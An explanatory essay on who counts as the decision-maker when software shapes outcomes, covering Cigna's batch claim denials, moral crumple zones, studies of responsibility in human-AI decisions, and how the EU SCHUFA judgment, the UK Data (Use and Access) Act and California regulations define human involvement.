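In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was short of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, a doctor who reviewed claims for Cigna, signed the denial letter. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that Dopke had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

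Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm checked each claim against a list of tests and the illnesses for which the company would cover them. It flagged the mismatches, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

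Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings. The figures come from an internal spreadsheet, and former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that those figures represent denials.

Dopke's signature records who denied the claim. A patient would reasonably take it to mean that a doctor had also considered the case, but a signature can't establish this.

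An average of 1.2 seconds per claim makes it very unlikely that the doctors read the patients' files. At that rate, Dopke's 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022 would have taken about 40 hours. Batching also changes the number of choices. If a doctor submits 50 denials with one click, that is one choice event, as when a developer approves changes to 40 files at once. Dopke's 121,000 denials might then amount to about 2,400 choices, and the 1.2 seconds would be an average across claims, not the time anyone spent looking at one. A longer time would be weaker evidence of whether a doctor read the file, since a doctor who takes five minutes over a claim may be reading or talking on the phone.

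Neither the signature nor the timing shows whether a denial was correct. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Denials could therefore be reversed, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

It also matters whether a doctor could take one claim out of a batch and open the file. If so, the doctor passed up a chance to check; otherwise, the only options were to submit the whole batch or refuse to. A doctor who had studied the list and agreed with every line would have signed as quickly as one who had never seen it.

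Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, created the list with a team at Cigna. He told ProPublica that having doctors review each rejection would be inefficient. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for without review. Officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. For a patient who wants to know why Cigna stopped paying for the test, the decision to add it to the list is a better unit of analysis than any of the signatures that followed.

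An auditor can therefore handle much of the Cigna case by recording the time spent, the files opened and the choices that shaped the list. But Muney argues in defence that the list was good enough to make individual review a waste of money. These records can show that nobody reviewed a claim, but they can't establish how much review the patient was owed.

### Blaming the nearest human

An angry patient would naturally blame the doctors first, because their names were on the letters. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such blame can be misplaced. When an automated system fails, a human operator who had limited control over it can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

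One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. However, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

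An investigator who analyzes only the last human choice, here the choice to shut off the pumps, leaves out the managers and whoever designed the control room.

Rules can also make the individual human the unit of responsibility. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft. The certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish argues that if the plane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane crashed, killing 228 people. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model.

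*The Start Button Problem* (2025) takes this to an extreme with an imaginary car factory in which robots do everything except press the start button. In a normal cycle, the paper treats the person who pressed the button as responsible for the cars. If the robots do something that person could neither foresee nor control, holding the person entirely responsible may be too much. Even in a normal cycle, giving them the credit seems generous. Pressing the button stands out because it is the only human choice in the factory's daily log, which doesn't include the people who designed the robots.

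The behavioural remedy is to record what the operator could see and to treat earlier choices as separate units of analysis. For example, the car that killed Elaine Herzberg had built-in automatic braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's setup disabled this braking whenever its self-driving software was in control. An investigator who lists that choice as a unit can question whoever made it as well as the safety driver.

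This remedy has no natural stopping point, since the managers at Three Mile Island answered to regulators, and the regulators to legislators. It also doesn't clear the operators. Elish accepts that they made the accident worse, and a longer list of choices can't determine how to divide the blame between them and the managers.

Operators don't always become crumple zones. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

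People also seem to hold a reviewer less responsible when they know how little the reviewer did. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, had 300 adults each read one of three stories about a legal decision that turned out badly, then rate the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI system from 1 to 7.

| What the AI did | Human reviewer | AI system |
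|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could check and reject | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Did most of the analysis, leaving the reviewer to check for obvious procedural errors and confirm | 3.9 | 4.8 |

Liu and Li's stories varied the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so it isn't clear which of these mattered. The stories also explained how limited the reviewer's role was, which early news reports of a real accident often don't.

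### One button or six

A company might try to keep a human responsible by leaving them some choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how the number of options affects an overseer's performance and sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people watch ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into difficulty, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

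In the first nine rounds, the AI always left a correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

Participants with one selectable action made more accurate decisions than the other groups, but felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less causally influential on the crash. Accuracy and felt responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between groups. According to the abstract, neither did ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results include a difference between the groups with one option and six.

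The human contributes little to the gain in accuracy. When there is only one button and it is always the right one, the only possible mistake is not pressing it. Cutting the options from six to two didn't help, perhaps because the AI removed the worst options first and left the hardest comparison to the human.

Participants with one selectable action could still reject it, so each press technically counts as a choice event, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, about 3%. Rejecting the action couldn't save the drone, and Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice. They warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices in place of meaningful ones. An auditor can guard against this by recording what each option would have done. That is easy in a simulation, but a hospital or a recruiter often can't know what would have happened if someone had taken the other option.

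The auditor also shouldn't rely on how responsible people feel. Participants left with two options after the AI had ruled out four felt about as responsible as participants who could choose from all six.

### Whose judgement a decision reflects

Those participants could see the greyed-out buttons, but the recruiter in the hiring example never sees the applicants below the cutoff and may not know why the software ranked the others as it did.

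*The decision-point-dilemma* (Crompton, 2021) starts from research showing that AI decision support can greatly influence its users. According to *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024), Crompton argues that this influence can make it hard to find a point in the process where the decision is purely human. Crompton also questions whether it is appropriate to blame users whose psychological biases incline them to rely too much on AI. An investigator who names the human as the chooser therefore seems to ignore the AI's influence, but otherwise has nobody to name.

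A choice point can still be a person's when an AI has influenced it, since people often choose under the influence of colleagues and advertisers. The investigator can record the recruiter as the chooser and the recommendation as information the recruiter saw, and can measure its influence by asking the recruiter for a first answer before showing the recommendation.

This works only if the software hasn't already influenced the first answer. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe several ways AI support can change how people decide over time. In one study they cite, finance professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do tasks without it. Buijsman and colleagues also argue that people's professional values can shift without their noticing.

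In the hiring example, the recruiter's first answers matched the software's recommendations for 60 of the 100 candidates. Suppose the number of matches rose by one each round, from 10 of 20 candidates in the first to 14 of 20 in the fifth. The recruiter may be learning to think like the software, and the switch fraction would miss this because it counts only changes from a first answer. The recruiter may also be getting better at spotting good candidates. To tell which, the company would need to compare this recruiter with one who never saw the software's recommendations, using far more than 20 candidates per round.

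Zeiser is more concerned with whether a decision reflects the values of the person who made it, a narrower sense of "attributability" than the one Porter and colleagues use. Zeiser's example is also a recruiter, Susan. If she read every application herself, she would aim for gender balance and diversity, sometimes give priority to team spirit or specialist skills, and be wary of workaholics. Instead, she uses software that ranks and recommends applicants, and she can't fully tell how it weighs experience against education. If she follows its suggestions, the outcome depends on value judgements she has never endorsed.

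Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It can exist even if the software makes no factual errors, and even if it happens to favour the same qualities as Susan.

Software that only provides information can produce a similar but subtler gap. If a program labels a mole "potentially cancerous", the doctor still decides whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. But the developers have already made value judgements about which data to use and what the program should detect. Doctors also rely on studies that other people designed, so some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Zeiser therefore suggests that attributability may be a matter of degree.

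One of Zeiser's remedies is to let users adjust the software to match their own values. This suits the behavioural account well, because an auditor can record the setting for how much experience counts as a choice event, whether Susan or the vendor made it.

Another remedy is to let users see the software's values and endorse them, but endorsement is harder to observe. Susan could tick a box to accept the weights as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed denials. Asking her to justify a particular rejection in her own words would be better, though she might be good at defending rankings she had merely accepted.

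There may also be no earlier choice to record. If the software learned from past hiring records to value experience over education, the auditor can find out who chose those records, but perhaps nobody chose that priority.

### Control without authorship

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that a person can fully control a decision without being its author. In Walton's example, a firm trains software on its hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can override any recommendation, and the firm can say afterwards that she made the decision. But neither she nor anyone else has judged what "high performer" ought to mean for this job. Unlike Elish's operators, who have too little control, Walton's recruiter has plenty, but she still inherits the standard she uses to choose.

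Walton mainly criticizes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons and that at least one person involved in its design or use have an appropriate moral understanding of it. A defender of the theory could say that the hiring software fails the first condition if its definition of merit is biased. Walton replies that even a good standard can lack an author. For example, software might sort support requests by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition that nobody disputes. The operator might accept every result without having decided how reliable the predictions must be before acting on them.

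On Walton's account, authorship requires someone to exercise judgement about five things:

- what the system is for
- what counts as a good output
- how to check the outputs
- whether to act on each one
- the final result that somebody will answer for

People earlier in the process can settle the first two, but the other three come up in every case. A doctor who uses AI to draft a clinical note can satisfy all five by adopting her profession's standards, checking the draft against what happened during the visit, correcting it and signing it.

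Walton thinks Zeiser's endorsement remedy is too weak, because a person may be able to endorse a standard when asked without having set or adopted it.

The five requirements correspond fairly well to choice points. Suppose the vendor could also have set the software to predict how long employees stay. Whoever bought it with its default target then made a choice, because accepting a default counts as a choice event. Under the behavioural account, the buyer is therefore a chooser, even though Walton finds no author in this case. Walton warns that blame tends to run "downhill" to the most junior and replaceable person. A record of the purchase helps the recruiter by giving investigators someone more senior to question.

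Walton distinguishes adopting a standard from merely buying a product that contains one. The difference depends on whether the buyer realised that they were choosing a definition of merit, which the record may not show. Minutes of a meeting where managers compared several targets would be good evidence that they did, unless the meeting was a formality.

Cigna's system, as ProPublica describes it, has almost the opposite problem from Walton's hiring software. Cigna officials considered the standard for the nerve test and weighed the extra denials against the savings, but the company did not check whether the standard suited each patient. Walton would find fault with both companies, since a serious failure at any of the five points can defeat authorship. But a single score for human involvement would not show that the hiring company needs to reconsider its standard, while Cigna needs to look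 at individual cases.

### Contributions that nobody can separate

Walton's recruiter receives a finished ranking from the software, but when a person and a chatbot work something out over a long conversation, the result may not show who contributed what. Ye (2026) calls this "contribution dissolution" in *When No One Owns the Judgment*. A person can type every sentence of a text whose central idea came from the AI, or have the AI write most of a text that follows the person's own plan.

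Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, try to separate the contributions by examining the conversation instead of the result. They break each goal into requirements and trace each requirement to the actions that led to it. Party $p$'s contribution to requirement $r$ in role $\rho$ is

$$M(p,\rho,r) = \sum_{a \in A_p} \mathbf{1}[\text{role}(a)=\rho]\; I(a \to r)$$

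Here $A_p$ is the set of actions that $p$ took in the conversation, and $I(a \to r)$ is the influence of action $a$ on the requirement. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ restricts the sum to actions in one role, such as shaping the goal or carrying it out. Influence can be indirect. Suppose a chatbot drafts a job advertisement, and reading it prompts the manager to ask for five years' experience. The manager created the requirement, but the chatbot also gets some credit for its draft.

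In 638 real conversations, AI accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and at least 96% of the execution. Its share of the goal-shaping was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims, so here too the figure depends on the level of detail analyzed. In data analysis, the AI eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. When ten people saw analyses of their own conversations, their estimates of who contributed what shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale.

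This method reveals much that isn't visible in the finished text. A language model assigns the influence scores, and Kim and colleagues found its labels more than 90% accurate when they checked a sample by hand. But even when a draft is connected to a later request, the manager might have made that request anyway. The method also can't trace ideas that came from outside the conversation.

Perfect tracing would not resolve Ye's main concern. Two scientists reviewing the same paper might take the same criticism from a chatbot. One checks it against the paper and comes to agree with it, while the other pastes it in without understanding it. If the first checks it on a printed copy, their logs could be identical. Ye calls the second reviewer's criticism an "unowned judgment" because nobody is prepared to stand behind it.

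Ye proposes checkpoints at which a named person must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it and take responsibility for correcting it. This requires more than a signature. An auditor can record the explanation, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether it is sound.

More detailed logging can also make the record less complete. Ye discusses interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists were often reluctant to tell colleagues that they used AI because it might make them look lazy. If a log can be used against the people in it, they have a reason to use a private chatbot instead, and an auditor may then find a document that appears entirely human-written.

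## How laws identify the decision and the AI's part in it

Data protection laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California give people extra rights when a company leaves an important decision about them to software. The company may have to explain how the software works or have a person review the case, and in the EU it may have to stop using the software that way. Whether these rules apply depends on what the decision was and whether a human took enough part in it.

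In the hiring example, the company could truthfully tell all 1,000 applicants that a manager chose who got each job. If only the hire counted as a decision, the applicant ranked 21st would have none of these rights, even though nobody read their application.

These laws determine who owes someone an explanation or a review of the decision, which is a narrower question than who deserves blame. Like the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin recommend, the laws don't depend on anyone's intentions. They differ from one another in how much weight they give to a reviewer's knowledge and authority.

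### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells predictions about whether people will pay what they owe. It compares each person with others who share certain characteristics and calculates a probability, known as a score. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

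SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used and how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

This defence mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. People subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender had made a decision, OQ couldn't demand this information from SCHUFA. The lender couldn't tell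 her much either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The CJEU answered more than five years after her complaint, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

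The Court divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, partly because the law's explanatory preface says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It concluded that the word can cover a credit score. The automation was easy to establish because software produced the score.

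The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan and the score is too low, the bank refuses in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the person significantly, even though the bank, not SCHUFA, refuses the loan. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it, giving it a determining role.

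The Court also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, as SCHUFA argued, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank would generally have none to give. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and thought it would let companies get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

On the behavioural account, there were two choice events. SCHUFA's software selected a score, and the lender then selected "refuse". The Court attached the legal duties to the score without holding that the lender made no decision. It left open whether the lender's refusal was also an automated decision.

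Moving the decision to an earlier stage had a large effect on SCHUFA's business, because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies. A German statute regulated the use of credit scores, and SCHUFA might have relied on it as legal authorisation. But German legislators had focused on regulating the lender's choice. The statute covered how companies use a score but not how an agency creates one, so the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that SCHUFA could rely on it.

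### What "draws strongly" measures

Whether a score is a decision now depends on what the buyer does with it. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the judgment but considers this test hard to apply. One bank might refuse everyone below a threshold, while another treats the same score as one factor among several. The score would then be a decision only at the first bank.

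The problem is worse because a credit agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, so it needs to know beforehand whether a score will count as a decision. It can't know this, because banks, landlords, employers and insurers may all use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers, along with the main factors that lowered them, however others later use the scores.

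Genicot's proposal would be simpler to administer, but a decision would no longer have to affect anybody. An agency would have "decided" about a person even if no lender ever opened their score. That may be acceptable for a right to information, since the person loses nothing by receiving an explanation they didn't need.

Another weakness of the evidence behind the judgment is that a refusal rate, like a recruiter's agreement rate, doesn't show how much the score mattered. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 95 of those 98 anyway because of their payslips, the scores changed only three decisions. If it looks only at the score, all 98 refusals depend on it. The refusal rate is the same in both cases.

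The phrase "draws strongly" suggests that the Court cared about reliance, so the bank that reads payslips could argue that it doesn't rely strongly on the score. But the Court treated the high refusal rate as enough and didn't require evidence of what banks would have done without SCHUFA. That evidence would be very hard for someone like OQ to get.

The finding also concerned only low scores, so it doesn't show how often banks lend to people with high ones. If a low score practically guarantees a refusal but a high score doesn't guarantee a loan, SCHUFA would not be counterfactually responsible for a refusal on Naumov and Tao's definition, because it couldn't have secured the loan. The Court's test is closer to what Naumov calls "seeing to it", where a party's action makes the outcome unavoidable, or nearly so.

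Lenders also decide which scores are too low. If a bank lowers its threshold and starts lending to people it used to turn away, some of SCHUFA's scores may no longer count as decisions, even though its software hasn't changed. The judgment doesn't assign a separate role to the person who set the threshold, although that choice partly explains why low scores lead to refusals.

### The proposed change to Article 22

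In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposed text describes when companies may make solely automated decisions and drops the wording about a right not to be subject to them. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

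The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the rewording. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The Council's compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), accordingly restores the wording about a right.

Both documents keep one part of the Commission's plan, a clarification of the exception for contracts. A company could rely on that exception even if a human could have made the same decision. For example, an employer with 200 applicants for one job might argue that automatic screening is necessary for entering into an employment contract, even though it could have paid someone to read the applications. It would still have to let applicants ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the result.

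The clarification appears in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals can influence how courts interpret a law, but they aren't binding as its articles are. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026) criticized the Council for moving much of the wider reform into recitals and guidance.

None of this has become law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until they finish, the existing Article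 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

The May text adds several definitions to the GDPR but does not define "decision". If the final law doesn't either, courts will probably keep using the broad meaning from SCHUFA. The change to the contract exception would affect when a company may automate a decision, but would not specify where that decision begins and ends.

### "No meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

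The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of traits such as performance at work. As in the EU, the special rules apply only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect.

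Companies can now make such decisions more freely, but they must tell people about each decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, are still prohibited, with exceptions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

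Neither the Act nor the GDPR defines "decision". British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU. In practice, a lot therefore depends on the ICO.

The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026, with added material on how companies can tell whether the new articles apply to them. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that a company must give people information about the actual outcome and "the specific aspects of their case that influenced it", and that repeating a general privacy notice isn't enough. This requirement helps to identify the unit of analysis.

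That requirement makes sense only if the decision is about one person. A company couldn't satisfy it by describing the ranking of 200 applicants as a single event. It would have to tell the applicant at rank 21 why they were ranked there, and presumably that only the top 20 went to the recruiter.

The ICO's older guidance on AI and data protection is more helpful on what makes a review meaningful. A reviewer should weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. The reviewer also needs the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Routinely applying what the software recommends is not enough, so a recruiter who presses "reject" after two seconds would not have carried out a meaningful review.

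A log can show whether the recruiter opened the application and could change the answer, but it is poor evidence of whether the recruiter was competent or weighed up the application.

The ICO's 2026 guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May, but in June the ICO still presented the guidance as a draft (ICO, 2026). It has promised to publish a revised *ADM impact assessment* alongside the final guidance, and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also due. Employers should check for a final version before relying on the draft.

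### What the ICO found among employers

Many companies seem not to realise that they make automated decisions. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to roughly 30 employers about how they use automation in recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions as part of this process".

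The words "as part of this process" matter because the ICO looks for automated decisions within the process, such as the step that removes an applicant before any person is involved. A person probably chose the successful candidate at nearly all of these employers, as the manager does in the hiring example, but the ICO evidently doesn't think this makes the whole process a human decision.

The misunderstanding may arise because employers count only hires as decisions, while the ICO counts what happens to each applicant. An employer that does this will conclude that it owes nobody an explanation and won't set up the safeguards.

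The study is good evidence that the misunderstanding exists, but it doesn't reliably show how common it is. The employers took part voluntarily, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes, so they may not be typical. Employers with something to hide would probably have stayed away, so the problem could be worse elsewhere, but heavy users of automation may have had more reason to talk to the regulator. The ICO's use of "likely" also shows that it was giving an assessment and had not made a formal finding against each employer.

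### "Replace or substantially replace" in California

In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy law. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. A company substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

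Human involvement has a specific meaning here. The person must

- know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the law treats the decision as made by software. A recruiter's review doesn't count as human involvement if a manager forbids departures from the ranking, even if the recruiter understands it and studies each application. The review also doesn't count if the recruiter has full authority but never looks beyond the recommendation.

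The main duties apply to "significant decisions", which include providing or denying jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet these duties. They must then notify people before using it, explain on request how it was used in their case, and in many situations let them opt out. In hiring, a company need not offer the opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

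The agency's 2024 draft was much closer to the SCHUFA test. It included software that substantially facilitates a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency removed this provision before adopting the regulations, so a reviewer can rely on a score almost completely and still count as the decision-maker if they meet the three conditions.

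The Californian conditions are easier for a company to apply than the SCHUFA test, because the company can check them before it makes any decisions. It can train its reviewers, give them access to the files and put their authority in writing. The SCHUFA test depends on how a bank uses a credit agency's scores, which the agency can't control.

The three conditions describe the reviewer and the review, but they don't measure whether either affected the result. In Douer and Meyer's model, a person who rationally uses a system much more accurate than they are contributes little, even if they make the final decision. A bank officer in that position would probably still satisfy all three conditions.

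### Behaviour, knowledge and authority

The SCHUFA test is the most behavioural of the three. A court can apply it by comparing scores with the bank's answers that followed, without finding out what the bank's staff knew or thought. The main evidence is a pattern over many cases, although the legal duty concerns the decision about one person.

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by using a reviewer who lacks either. The SCHUFA judgment makes even a competent reviewer less useful to companies, because if the score already counts as an automated decision, a review at the bank comes too late to make it a human one.

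Authority fits quite easily into the behavioural account, since it concerns which options a person has. But an investigator has to look beyond the options shown on screen, because a working "interview" button gives its user little authority if the manager reverses every use of it.

Knowledge is harder for outsiders to check than actions are, because two recruiters can see the same screen and press the same buttons when only one of them understands the ranking. But an investigator could test both recruiters by asking them to interpret the output for sample cases, so the law still relies on something outsiders can check, and this kind of knowledge is much less private than a motive.

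Motives don't matter in any of the tests. If a trained recruiter read every application carefully and rejected everyone with a foreign surname, those rejections would count as human decisions in the UK and California, and the rules on automated decisions wouldn't apply. The applicants would have to rely on discrimination law. It is reasonable to leave such cases to that law, but this can surprise someone who assumes that human involvement makes a decision fair.

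### The hiring example under the three tests

The result for the applicant at rank 21 is the same under all three tests. The software put the applicant below the cutoff, and nobody looked at the application. In the EU, the company could try to argue that the ranking only prepared for the manager's choice, but the Court rejected that argument for credit scores. The GDPR's preface also gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Under the UK test, the rejection had no meaningful human involvement because no human was involved at all. Under the California test, nobody reviewed the output or any other information about the applicant.

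A human set the cutoff at 20, but it would be odd to count this as involvement in rejecting a particular person, because whoever set it had never seen the application. The Californian conditions clearly don't count it as human involvement, and the ICO's older guidance suggests the same. Treating the rejection as automated doesn't clear the person who set the cutoff of responsibility, and the company that uses the software still owes the duties.

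The tests begin to give different results once an applicant reaches the recruiter. The table compares four rejected applicants, on the assumption that the company is large enough for Californian law to apply.

| How the rejection happened | EU, following SCHUFA | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant was at rank 21 and nobody saw the application | Automated | Automated | Automated |
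| The recruiter pressed "reject" after two seconds, as they do whenever the software recommends it | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| A trained recruiter with full authority read the application, but almost always follows the software | Possibly automated | Probably human | Human |
| An untrained recruiter read the application and misunderstood the ranking, but often overrides the software | Probably human | Unclear | Automated |

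The trained recruiter and the untrained one get opposite results in the EU and California. The main test under SCHUFA is whether rejections follow the software's output, and the trained recruiter's rejections follow it much more reliably. California's conditions concern the quality of the reviewer, and the untrained recruiter fails the first. The untrained recruiter may well pose a greater risk to applicants, but the software has less influence over that recruiter's answers.

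The recruiter whose 100 answers the auditor measured is a borderline case. The software recommended rejecting 50 candidates, and the recruiter rejected 45 of them, or 90%. The Court gave no figure for "almost all cases", so it is unclear whether 90% qualifies. The recruiter's first answers show that they would have rejected 30 of the 50 without any advice. The recommendations therefore led to 15 of the 45 rejections, which seems a much weaker influence than 90% suggests.

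Another reason to doubt that SCHUFA covers this recruiter is that the Court was worried about a gap between two organisations, where one had the explanation and the other made the refusal. In the hiring example, the same company runs the software and employs the recruiter, so applicants can seek an explanation from the company that refused them, and a court might decide that the broad reading isn't needed. If a separate vendor ranked applicants by its own secret method and sold the results to employers, the case would be much more like SCHUFA's, and the vendor itself might owe applicants an explanation.

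In the UK, this recruiter's involvement is probably meaningful, because they read the applications, could change any answer, and sometimes overrode the software. The company would still have to consider how far profiling produced the result, but the overrides would support its case. The overrides would matter less in California, where a recruiter could satisfy the conditions without overriding the software.

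The tests therefore differ most in how they treat the fifteen applicants who had interviews until the software's recommendation changed the recruiter's mind. In California, these applicants would have no rights under these regulations if the recruiter met the conditions. They probably wouldn't have any in the UK either, but they might in the EU.

All three tests also leave out the pattern over the five rounds. If no applicant over 50 ever reaches the shortlist, each of them may have a right to an explanation of their own case, but the explanations could all look reasonable. To see the pattern, an applicant would need information about the decisions on other applicants, which this right doesn't cover.

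The tests give companies different reasons to add human reviewers. A Californian company could take the 180 exclusions outside the scope of the regulations by having a trained recruiter read each of those applications, with the authority to change the outcome. At three minutes each, that would take nine hours a round. In the EU, the same review might make no legal difference if the recruiter then followed the ranking almost every time.

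## Auditing AI involvement step by step

A company that has trained its reviewers and given them authority still has to convince outsiders that they actually review decisions. In the EU, people affected by certain decisions that use high-risk AI systems have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. But *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that the duty to keep the logs that could support an explanation doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, an auditor may have to decide which records to request as well as what to count in them.

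### Decisional value scores

Waters and colleagues count decisions to calculate what they call decisional value scores, which measure how well a system's decisions meet a chosen standard. Each decision $i$ has a rating $a_i$ for how well it meets the standard and a size $D_i$, which is normally 1. The number of decisions is $N$.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $D_i a_i$ | How well one decision meets the standard |
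| Total | $\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i a_i$ | The sum over all decisions |
| Ratio | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i a_i$, with each $a_i$ either 0 or 1 | The share of decisions that meet the standard |
| Average | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i a_i$, with each $a_i$ anywhere from 0 to 1 | How well decisions meet the standard on average |

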